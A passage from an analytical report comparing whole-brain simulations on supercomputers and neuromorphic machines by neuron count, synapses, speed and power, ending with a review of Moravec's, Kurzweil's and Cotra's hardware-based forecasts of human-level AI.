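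The mouse brain simulation ran on Fugaku, the Japanese successor to the K computer. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 of the machine's processors, about one for every 62 neurons. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

These figures give a rough measurement of how much computing a detailed neuron takes in practice. The team estimated that the program sustained 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it did so for 32 seconds per simulated second, each neuron needed

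7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP

for one second of activity. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for models at this level of detail, once corrected, was 10^21, so a real program roughly bears it out. The agreement is looser than it seems, because the speed and the arithmetic rate may come from different runs and most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum.

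Simpler copies of neurons could reduce this figure. The Branch-ELM, which predicts a detailed model cell's spikes with about 8,000 parameters, takes at most 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP per simulated second. If a network of such copies behaved like a network of the originals, which nobody has shown, it would need about 1,600 times less arithmetic.

In its announcement, the Allen Institute suggested using the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. Studying seizures is the more plausible use because they consist of electrical activity that the model already simulates. The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and no detailed sensory input, so it can't form the memories that Alzheimer's disease destroys. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run a technical milestone, and Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, said it was "only the first step".

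### The cortex planned for JUPITER

At the Jülich research centre in Germany, Markus Diesmann's group wants to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. In early 2026 Futurism reported that the team had shown the month before that such a network could run on the machine. The underlying paper, by Golosio and colleagues, only extrapolates to a network of that size on JUPITER. Its largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion connections and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer.

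The group also studied networks larger than they could run. In their software, each GPU builds its own part of the network without exchanging messages with the others. Four GPUs can therefore build the parts they would hold in a network spread over thousands, which lets the group measure how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. They estimated that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion connections and build them in about a minute and a half. No spikes travel in such a test, so it can't measure how fast the full network would run.

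JUPITER would also have to hold more synapses per chip. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a climate simulation that used 20,480 of JUPITER's chips. Spreading 100 trillion synapses over that many chips would put 4.9 billion on each, nearly twice as many as on each GPU in the Leonardo test. JUPITER's chips have more memory, so this may well be feasible.

The full simulation does not appear to have happened yet. When NVIDIA reviewed the machine's first year in June 2026, the brain project it described was CytoNet, an AI model trained on images of 21 postmortem human brains. It helps map the structure of brain tissue but does not simulate neurons.

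Jülich's approach would still add something to the Chinese models because its software stores every synapse individually, which Golosio and colleagues note that Fudan's does not. This lets the software change individual synapses, so it could eventually include learning. It has also run a smaller, more realistically wired model of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. The model represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre, and has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. On 32 GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

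### CerebroSim on LineShine

The largest of the recent runs was on LineShine in 2026, when a team mostly from Sun Yat-sen University used 18,432 of its 22,680 nodes to run CerebroSim with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice Fudan's total. A node is one computer within the larger machine, and each LineShine node has two processors with 608 cores in total.

The three methods that made this possible deal with messages between processors, conflicts within a processor, and memory.

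Simulators usually send every spike to every copy of the program, and each copy discards the ones it doesn't need. CerebroSim delivers spikes only to the copies that hold their target neurons, passing them along fixed routes through other copies. Each copy along the route keeps the spikes meant for its own neurons and repacks the rest with others going in the same direction. The network then carries fewer, larger messages, and the processors spend less time filtering.

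Threads, or streams of instructions, can conflict when they update the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's total input is 5, and two spikes arrive that should add 2 and 3. If two threads both read the 5 before either writes its answer, one writes 7 and the other 8, and the last one written replaces the other, so the total is wrong when it should be 10. Programs usually prevent this by locking a neuron while one thread updates it, which makes the other threads wait. CerebroSim instead gives each thread its own share of the neurons. Every thread looks through all the arriving spikes but updates only its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place. The program also fetches the next synapse from memory while it works on the current one. Fetching further ahead slowed it down, because most of the extra synapses were not needed.

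To save memory, CerebroSim regenerates synapses from a seed instead of storing them, which requires a huge supply of random numbers. Feng and colleagues generated these numbers with the matrix-multiplication circuits in LineShine's cores, which a spiking network otherwise hardly uses. This works because multiplication thoroughly scrambles a number's digits.

The program scaled well. When the team increased the model and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main part of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. Dividing the same whole-brain model among four times as many nodes made the simulation about 3.8 times faster. Efficiency fell to 71% when the team spread a half-sized brain model over all 18,432 nodes, because each node had too little calculation to keep it busy while messages travelled.

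### The missing speed

Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity they simulated, so outsiders can't calculate how fast CerebroSim ran compared with real time. The main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computing. CerebroSim was about 45 times slower than Fudan's model at its fastest if that phase covered one second of activity, but more than twice as fast if it covered 100 seconds.

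The total arithmetic doesn't establish how much simulated time the run covered. Sustaining 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 2,900 seconds comes to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. If simple neurons on this scale need Schons's 10^19 FLOP per simulated second, the run covered about seven seconds. If they need only Carlsmith's 10^15, it covered nearly 20 hours.

### One percent of peak

Each LineShine node has a peak speed of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the nodes that CerebroSim used had a combined peak of

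18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10^15, which is 1.1% of that.

This is not a sign of bad programming, because LineShine also falls below 1% of its peak on HPCG, a standard test that depends mostly on moving data. El Capitan, the American supercomputer in second place, has a different design built around GPUs, but its speed also fell about a hundredfold, from 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack to 17.41 × 10^15 on HPCG, according to Ma (2026) in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*. The mouse cortex model did slightly better, sustaining a little under 2% of Fugaku's speed, which GeekWire puts at more than 400 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

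Comparing an estimate for the brain with a supercomputer's headline speed is therefore likely to give a result that is wrong by a factor of 50 to 100. A common estimate for a spiking network the size of a brain is 10^18 FLOP/s, and the nodes that CerebroSim used have a combined peak of about twice that. At CerebroSim's sustained speed, however, the arithmetic for one second of brain activity would take about 41 seconds. If the neurons were as detailed as those in the mouse model, simulating one second would take about a day, even if the brain fitted in memory.

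A higher percentage would not necessarily mean a better simulation, though. A program that recalculated every synapse at every step, including those with no spike to handle, would keep the arithmetic units much busier but might simulate less of a brain per second. The real-time factor is more useful because wasted work does not improve it.

The idle circuits still use power. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) rates LineShine's processors at 690 watts each. At that rating, the 36,864 processors CerebroSim used would draw about 25 megawatts, roughly what 1.3 million human brains use.

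### What a full count of neurons establishes

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Plasticity | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | simple spiking | cortex statistics | yes | 147,456 processors | about 640 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | integrate-and-fire | random | some synapses | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
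| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire | one man's scans | no | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | branching, detailed | mouse databases | no | 145,728 processors | up to 32 |
| Jülich macaque areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | integrate-and-fire | anatomical data | no | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | integrate-and-fire | scan statistics | no | 18,432 nodes | not published |

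The two largest runs show that existing supercomputers can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, about as many neurons as a human brain has, and deliver their spikes to the right places. This was not obvious in advance, because such networks are badly suited to ordinary processors. Speed is still a problem. Fudan's model is the only one of this size with a published speed, and it took over a minute to simulate one second.

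The neuron count makes these models sound closer to a human brain than they are. About four-fifths of the neurons in Fudan's model are in the cerebellum, and because they have only 100 inputs each, including them takes little computing. The number of synapses is a fairer measure. CerebroSim has about 1,160 per neuron, near the bottom of the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000.

The wiring of these models is a bigger weakness than their size. CerebroSim also takes its connection probabilities from a diffusion scan, and it draws the strengths and delays of its synapses at random from bell curves. Such a scan can show a thick bundle of fibres between two regions, but not which cells connect or how strongly, and a person's memories depend on those details. Two people with similar scans would get similar models, even if one spoke only Portuguese and the other only Korean. Shiu's fly model has 50 million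 mapped connections, which is more measured wiring than in Fudan's human model, whose long-distance connections are based on about 4 million numbers.

Researchers have also tested the human-sized models much less than the fly model, and their tests were less demanding than Shiu's. The evidence that CerebroSim behaves like a brain consists of plots of 5,638 neurons from an area that handles touch, in a normal version and an epileptic one. The epileptic version fires more irregularly, as the team expected. Feng and colleagues also mention an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking models and functional MRI, which they hope better models of blood flow will resolve.

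These runs also didn't measure how much computing learning would need. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set its rules for a whole brain. Adding it would also mean storing the synapses, which would take 1,600 terabytes at 16 bytes each. The nodes that CerebroSim used have enough memory for this, about 10,600 terabytes, but only about 1,200 terabytes of it is the fast kind next to the processors, and the program needs some of that for other things. A learning version would have to keep at least a quarter of its synapses in slower memory, and it would have to write changes back as well as read. The team could measure how much slower it would run on the same machine, even with a made-up learning rule.

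## Neuromorphic computers built to brain-like scale

Brain simulations leave most of a supercomputer's arithmetic circuits idle but still drawing power. Designers of neuromorphic computers try to avoid this waste by keeping memory beside thousands of small processing units and having each unit use less power when no spikes are arriving. Several groups have built such machines with room for a billion or more model neurons. The machines are fast and use little power, but no group seems to have published a run on one with close to as many synapses as a human brain.

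### How the machines save work

Oliver Rhodes, who works on these systems at the University of Manchester, explained in an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that an arriving spike triggers work, and that a processor with no spikes to respond to can go to sleep. The hardware itself is event-driven, so skipping an update saves power as well as time. The savings are smaller for the neurons themselves, because many machines still update every neuron at each time step.

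Memory is much faster to read when it sits beside the processing units. Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer the size of a microwave oven, can read its memory at 1.6 × 10^16 bytes per second, according to its maker, Intel. Matching that rate would take 4,000 LineShine processors reading from their fastest memory. But those processors would have 128 terabytes of that memory, while Hala Point's 128 billion synapses fill only about 128 gigabytes at one byte each.

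Most neuromorphic machines are digital, so they calculate each neuron's voltage as a number. Some do this with small general-purpose processors running software, and others with circuits designed for the job. A third digital option is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) recommends these chips for neuroscience because researchers can adapt them to new models of neurons and synapses, whereas the circuits of a purpose-built chip are permanent. In an analog machine, each neuron is a circuit with a real voltage that rises and leaks away by itself.

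### SpiNNaker and its five-byte messages

SpiNNaker, short for "spiking neural network architecture", is a digital machine in Manchester with a million processors of a type made for mobile phones. Each processor simulates many neurons in turn, and researchers can change the neuron model in software. The builders switched on the millionth processor in 2018. According to the University of Manchester's *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time*, the project had received £15 million in funding, and the machine could do more than 200 trillion actions per second.

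SpiNNaker's designers paid special attention to how spikes travel. LineShine's links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, far more than a single spike needs. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newer version of the machine sends spikes in messages as short as 40 bits, or five bytes. Each message includes a number identifying the neuron that fired, but no list of targets. The router on each chip looks up this number in a table to find which neighbouring chips and local processors need a copy, so a single spike branches out as it travels through the machine.

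*World's largest supercomputer 'brain' powered up in Manchester* (Tyson, 2018) reported that the original machine could model a billion neurons in real time. Each processor would then handle 1,000 neurons and could perform about 200 actions per millisecond for each neuron. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive ten spikes per second gets 100 spikes in a millisecond, so the processor could perform only two actions per spike. The machine could therefore model a billion neurons in real time only if they fired rarely or had few synapses. The University of Manchester's *SpiNNaker* gives a lower capacity, a network on the scale of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The university has also lent or sold about 100 smaller machines to other laboratories.

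TU Dresden and the University of Manchester developed SpiNNaker2. Each chip has 152 processors, up from 18 in the original SpiNNaker, and can simulate 150,000 neurons in one-millisecond steps while handling 1.8 billion synaptic events per second. That is 12,000 events per neuron per second, enough for 10,000 synapses that each receive about one spike per second. Each chip can also use up to 8 gigabytes of external memory, enough to store about 13,000 four-byte synapses per neuron. In theory, SpiNNaker2 can therefore give its neurons as many connections as real ones have.

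The largest SpiNNaker2 machine began operating in Dresden in April 2025. It has 35,000 chips, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Based on Scholze and colleagues' figures, that is enough to simulate about 5 billion neurons and process 6 × 10^13 synaptic events per second.

Announcements about these machines sometimes give capacities that are far too high. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world's largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) reports that a machine with about 4,320 chips would simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it could simulate about 650 million. GlobalFoundries, which makes the chip, said that SpiNNaker2 could scale to 70,000 chips, and a system of that size would reach 10.5 billion. Somebody probably attached the capacity of the largest planned system to a much smaller one.

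Leipzig bought its machine for drug discovery. *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, describes a smaller machine with 1,152 chips. Researchers there have started by using it to calculate how heat flows through objects.

### BrainScaleS runs faster than life

Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS is an analog machine. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), its engineers build the neuron circuits on whole wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips. The circuits behave like neurons but charge and discharge much faster than a cell membrane. BrainScaleS can run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, according to the tutorial *Brain inspired computing with SpiNNaker*.

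At that speed, a year of simulated activity takes 53 minutes, so researchers can study slow learning that would take far too long to simulate on a supercomputer. The disadvantage is that everything else has to keep up. A neuron that fires once per simulated second sends 10,000 spikes per second of outside time, and a million such neurons send 10 billion. BrainScaleS is better evidence about how fast artificial neurons can run than about how many of them engineers can connect. (Its separate neuron circuits might also matter for consciousness if integrated information theory is right.)

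### TrueNorth, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey

IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has digital circuits designed to simulate neurons. Each chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and uses about 65 milliwatts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). To fit so many neurons on a chip, its designers limited each one to 256 inputs, far fewer than most neurons in the cortex have. TrueNorth is now mainly of historical interest, but it convinced many engineers that event-driven chips could run on very little power.

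Intel's Loihi 2 chip has about as many neurons, but researchers can program their behaviour and distribute inputs among them much less evenly. Hala Point, a research prototype that Intel delivered to Sandia in 2024, contains 1,152 of these chips, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses in total. Intel reports that it uses at most 2,600 watts and can run all its neurons 20 times faster than real time, a real-time factor of 0.05.

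Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China have since built Darwin Monkey, a machine with more neurons. It has over 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and uses about 2,000 watts, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Its builders have used it to simulate the brains of zebrafish and mice, and to run a DeepSeek language model on reasoning, writing and mathematics problems.

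Darwin Monkey has only about 50 synapses per neuron, though Live Science describes it as roughly comparable to a macaque's brain. Jülich's model of 32 areas of macaque cortex has 24 billion synapses for 4.1 million neurons. Darwin Monkey has enough synapses for about four such models, which would have 17 million neurons in total.

### A fly brain on twelve chips

The best published test of these chips on real wiring used Shiu's model of the fruit fly brain. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, moved the model from an ordinary simulator to Intel's chips. They merged the synapses between each pair of neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. They also rounded the model's numbers, because the chips do only simple arithmetic. Then they switched on about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, as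 Shiu had done, and checked that the other neurons fired at similar rates in the original and on the chips.

The model ran more than 100 times faster than on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. This is strong evidence for event-driven processing, because ordinary processors handle irregular wiring like the fly's badly. But like Shiu's original, the model could not learn.

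The simulation also needed 12 Loihi 2 chips to hold the fly brain's 140,000 neurons. In theory, those chips have room for 12 million neurons and 1.4 billion synapses, so the fly brain used only about 1% of either. Some of its neurons have more than 10,000 inputs, and each small processing unit on a chip has very little memory. Better ways of dividing up the network might fit more neurons on a chip. At the density that Wang and colleagues achieved, all of Hala Point would hold about 13 million neurons, or 96 fly brains.

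### DeepSouth and the brain's rate

In December 2023 André van Schaik, who then led a neuromorphic research centre at Western Sydney University, announced a machine called DeepSouth. According to the university's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer*, it would use FPGAs to do 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, about as many as a human brain, and would be running by April 2024. A machine does one synaptic operation each time it handles one spike at one synapse.

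Whether 228 trillion is the brain's rate depends on how often its neurons fire. For a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses, the calculation is

2 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second = 200 trillion per second

2 × 10^14 synapses × 10 spikes per second = 2,000 trillion per second.

DeepSouth would slightly exceed the first rate and fall short of the second by a factor of about nine. The lower firing rate is much more realistic, given the brain's limited energy supply. So the claim about speed was reasonable, provided that one simple operation is enough for each spike. But the same announcement also says the brain performs 10^18 mathematical operations per second, about 4,400 for every synaptic operation DeepSouth would do.

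The university did not announce how many neurons or synapses DeepSouth would have, or how much power it would use. Data Center Dynamics wrote at the time that little information about the hardware was available. Storing 2 × 10^14 synapses at four bytes each would take 800 terabytes, although a program could avoid storing most of that data by regenerating the synapses, as CerebroSim does.

There seems to be no public evidence that DeepSouth ever went into operation. Van Schaik gave a talk about it in the Netherlands on 23 April 2024 (University of Groningen, *CogniGron Seminar by André van Schaik (Western Sydney)*, 2024), but no published results followed. He left Western Sydney that year and now directs a new centre at the University of Manchester. The new centre has SpiNNaker, SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 hardware but does not mention DeepSouth. In early 2026 the home page of Western Sydney University's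 centre still described the machine only as having "been announced". The team may have run parts of it without publicity, but until someone publishes a result, DeepSouth is evidence only of what its designers planned.

### Matching the rate without the scale

Hala Point has been running at Sandia since 2024, and its top speed is even higher, at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is in the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain, which is 10^13 to 10^15. But the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Hala Point has

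128 billion ÷ 10^14 ≈ one 800th as many

128 billion ÷ 10^15 ≈ one 8,000th as many.

Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in a brain. It reaches the brain's rate of synaptic operations because it can use each synapse about 3,000 times per second, far more often than any biological neuron can fire. Most of its speed is therefore useful only for running a small network faster than real time.

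That extra speed can't easily make up for the missing synapses. In principle, Hala Point could load one piece of a large brain model, simulate it briefly, save it and load the next. But it would have to read the synapses from outside memory, losing the advantage of having memory beside its processing units. Its chips exchange data at 5 × 10^12 bytes per second. Even if outside memory were that fast, reading 10^14 four-byte synapses once would take 80 seconds.

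The missing synapses matter because a brain stores what it has learned in its synapses. A network that uses 128 billion weights 3,000 times a second does about as many operations as one that uses 380 trillion weights once a second, but it can store far less. Judging whether a machine could hold a brain therefore requires knowing how many synapses the machine has and whether its operations per second include repeated use of the same ones.

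### Comparing power with the brain's 20 watts

Hala Point uses as much power as 130 human brains but has at most about a thousandth of one brain's synapses. The last column of this table shows how much power each machine would use if it were scaled up proportionally to 10^14 synapses, the low estimate for a brain.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power | Power for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
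| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.065 W | 25 kilowatts |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2,600 W | 2 megawatts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | 2,000 W | 2 megawatts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 W | 2–20 W |

Multiplication like this is common and gives very unreliable results. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”* estimated that 87 Hala Points would have 100 billion neurons and use 226 kilowatts. But they would have only 11 trillion synapses. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts, and reaching 1,000 trillion would take 20 megawatts.

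Multiplying one chip's power by the number of chips underestimates a machine's total power because it leaves out the other hardware. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) estimates Hala Point's power this way, multiplying one Loihi 2 chip's worst-case consumption, about 1 watt, by 1,152. The result is less than half of the 2,600-watt maximum given by Intel. It omits Hala Point's more than 2,300 ordinary processors and the links between its chips. The 25-kilowatt figure for TrueNorth is probably too low for the same reason.

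Separate machines also aren't equivalent to one large network. Inside Hala Point, processing units can exchange 3.5 × 10^15 bytes per second in total, 700 times as much as the links between chips can carry. A brain model spread over 780 such machines would send many of its spikes over longer and slower links, and the estimate doesn't include the power those links would use.

The chips may also hold much less than their nominal capacity, as happened with the fly, whose 15 million connections took 12 chips. At that density, 10^14 synapses would need 80 million Loihi 2 chips, which would draw 180 megawatts if each used its share of Hala Point's maximum power. Estimates for a human brain on the same hardware therefore range from 226 kilowatts to 180 megawatts, depending on which figure is scaled up.

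Energy per synaptic event is a better measure, if someone has measured it on a real network. A brain using 20 watts for 10^14 events per second uses 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event, including the energy for everything else it does. Dividing Hala Point's maximum power by its maximum rate gives about 7 picojoules, but the machine would rarely be that busy in practice. If every synapse received one spike per simulated second and the machine ran at 20 times real time, it would use up to 1,000 picojoules per event. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* reports 25,000 picojoules per event for a model of a small piece of cortex, which ran about 1.2 times faster than real time on one chip. At that energy per event, 10^14 events per second would take 2.5 megawatts.

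Christian Mayr, who led the development of SpiNNaker2, told the Leipziger Zeitung (2025) that the chip is about a thousand times more efficient than a GPU and about a thousand times less efficient than the brain. By that estimate, a brain simulation would need about 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. Simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 570,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, and Scholze and colleagues report that each uses up to 250 milliwatts before doing any work. At that level, the chips would use about 140 kilowatts while idle, so Mayr's estimate looks optimistic for a brain simulation.

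### Tests against ordinary processors

Neuromorphic chips do best on small networks whose neurons fire rarely and that have to respond immediately. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares one SpiNNaker2 chip with two ordinary processors and a consumer GPU on the same spiking network. The SpiNNaker2 chip used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules for the simulation. The ordinary processors used 2.1 to 2.6 joules, at least 2,600 times as much, and the GPU used even more. But the SpiNNaker2 system used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the others to exchange data with the computer that controlled it, which could cancel much of the saving on a short job.

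Intel reports that systems with Loihi chips have solved some AI and optimisation problems up to 50 times faster than conventional processors, using a hundredth of the energy. The results it cites are mostly for small tasks, such as processing sound and video in a device that can't send the data elsewhere. Loihi has an advantage there because it can process each input as it arrives. A GPU is most efficient when it waits to collect many inputs and processes them together.

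The headline result for Hala Point is harder to interpret. Intel reports 20,000 trillion operations per second in total and 15 trillion per second per watt, an efficiency as good as or better than that of GPUs. The test network did nothing useful, since its input was random noise. Its engineers had removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at once, so only about one in a hundred of the original network's multiplications was necessary. Since Hala Point can process only 380 trillion synapses per second, most of the 20,000 trillion operations must be ones it skipped. Skipping them is a real saving, but a GPU might save as much by running a smaller network designed for it.

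Wang and colleagues note that GPUs have worked better than neuromorphic machines for brain models whose neurons and connections are all much alike. Loihi 2's advantage on the fly model came from the fly's very uneven wiring.

### Why leading AI systems run on GPUs

Memory is one obstacle. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit on three Blackwell Ultra chips, but at one synapse each they would need six Hala Points. Darwin Monkey has about 100 billion synapses, so the DeepSeek model it ran was probably much smaller than V3. Running a language model also consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers, which GPUs do very efficiently, especially when they serve many users at once.

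Training is a bigger obstacle for networks that use spikes. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would change the result, but in a spiking network a small change often has no effect until it adds or removes a spike. Researchers have ways around this, but Mayr says that nobody can train detailed models of neurons as effectively as today's AI models. His team therefore copied only the brain's general layout and let SpiNNaker2 run conventional networks too. Rhodes says that keeping memory close to the processing units limits which algorithms can run, and part of his group's work is to design algorithms that fit.

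The builders reply that AI models are becoming better suited to their machines. V3 already uses only about 6% of its parameters for each token, and Scholze and colleagues expect newer models to divide their work into much smaller pieces and skip most of them. They argue that GPUs handle such scattered work badly, but admit that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI. Mayr claims that SpiNNaker2 already runs standard language models three times faster than an Nvidia board, with an eighteenth of the energy. That saving would be large but far short of a factor of a thousand, and he did not say which models or board he meant.

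Intel also argues that a machine able to keep learning from new data would not need the expensive periodic retraining that language models go through. Hala Point's hardware supports changing connections, but Intel presents continuous learning in large language models as a goal for future systems. V3 also weakens the argument from sparsity. It skips most of its parameters and still runs well on GPUs, because its designers arranged the active ones in large blocks. Neuromorphic machines would have a clearer advantage if models with finely scattered activity turned out to work better, but so far the leading companies have mostly chosen models that suit the chips they own.

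The builders' case is stronger for simulating brains. When van Schaik announced DeepSouth, he argued that GPUs and ordinary processors are too slow and use too much power for brain-like networks, and Fudan's human-scale model does run far slower than real time on GPUs. But the company that sells SpiNNaker2 is now looking for customers outside neuroscience. According to Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, it has changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity and is expanding into running AI models. Its new machine at Jülich has 656,640 processors, the same number as Leipzig's. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* that investors had put a total of $90 million into the company.

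## Forecasts of human-level AI from brain-level hardware

Forecasters can use an estimate of the brain's processing rate to predict when human-level AI will arrive, by extrapolating the falling price of computing to the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. Hans Moravec began doing this in the 1970s, and Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. Hardware has since passed most of the thresholds they set, so we can check whether brain-level hardware brought human-level ability.

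### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecasts changed over 30 years. In the early 1970s he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the field needed a machine about a million times faster.

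| Forecast made | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

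The first two dates depended on a huge project that nobody funded. After that, Moravec based his forecasts on falling hardware prices. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to doing the work of one person. He was wrong, because companies now spend far more than that on training AI systems, since they can copy the result for millions of users.

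In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his higher estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010, and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2023. In a 2005 book he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation as a person would. He expected the "singularity", a profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence, at about 2045.

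Moravec's price forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices were close to his projected line, which reached his estimate for a brain around 2020. Kurzweil's own price chart, discussed in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, ends in 2023 at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, slightly above Moravec's estimate for a brain but about 150 times below Kurzweil's. Part of Kurzweil's miss may depend on what counts as a calculation. He had assumed the simple calculations in neural networks would be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones.

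Supercomputers reached these speeds much earlier. Several could do more than 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The fastest machines reached Kurzweil's figure a few years after 2010, and LineShine's Linpack speed is now about a hundred times that figure.

### Why brain-level hardware was not enough

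None of these machines became intelligent when it passed the mark, because nobody had a program that could make it intelligent. Kurzweil had warned that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design, since brain scanners were improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he never compared the rate of this progress with that of hardware, so he gave no good reason to expect the software and hardware to be ready at the same time. Today's leading systems learned mostly from text, images and practice problems, and their designers copied very little from brain scans.

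Moravec had better evidence that computing power mattered. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second because funding had shrunk and more groups were sharing it. Between 1990 and 1998, the speed of the researchers' machines rose to about 500 million instructions per second, and programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. This suggests that a shortage of computing had been holding AI back, but it doesn't show how much a human-level system would need.

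He tried to get that number from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of

200,000,000 × 16,000 ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a different guess would have fitted a different estimate. Phones now run stronger chess programs than Deep Blue with much less computing, so the hardware that first achieves an ability is a poor guide to how much the ability needs.

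### Cotra's biological anchors

Training a system takes far more computing than running it. A machine working at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about three years to do the 10^23 FLOP that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 3,000 years to do 10^26. Moravec had suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the robots' own computers, but he didn't include training in his forecast dates.

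*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, bases its forecast on the computing needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing this would take with the methods of 2020, giving six estimates based on different facts about biology.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does

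10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

in that time. This was only about ten times the computing that went into AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and cost about $1 million to train.

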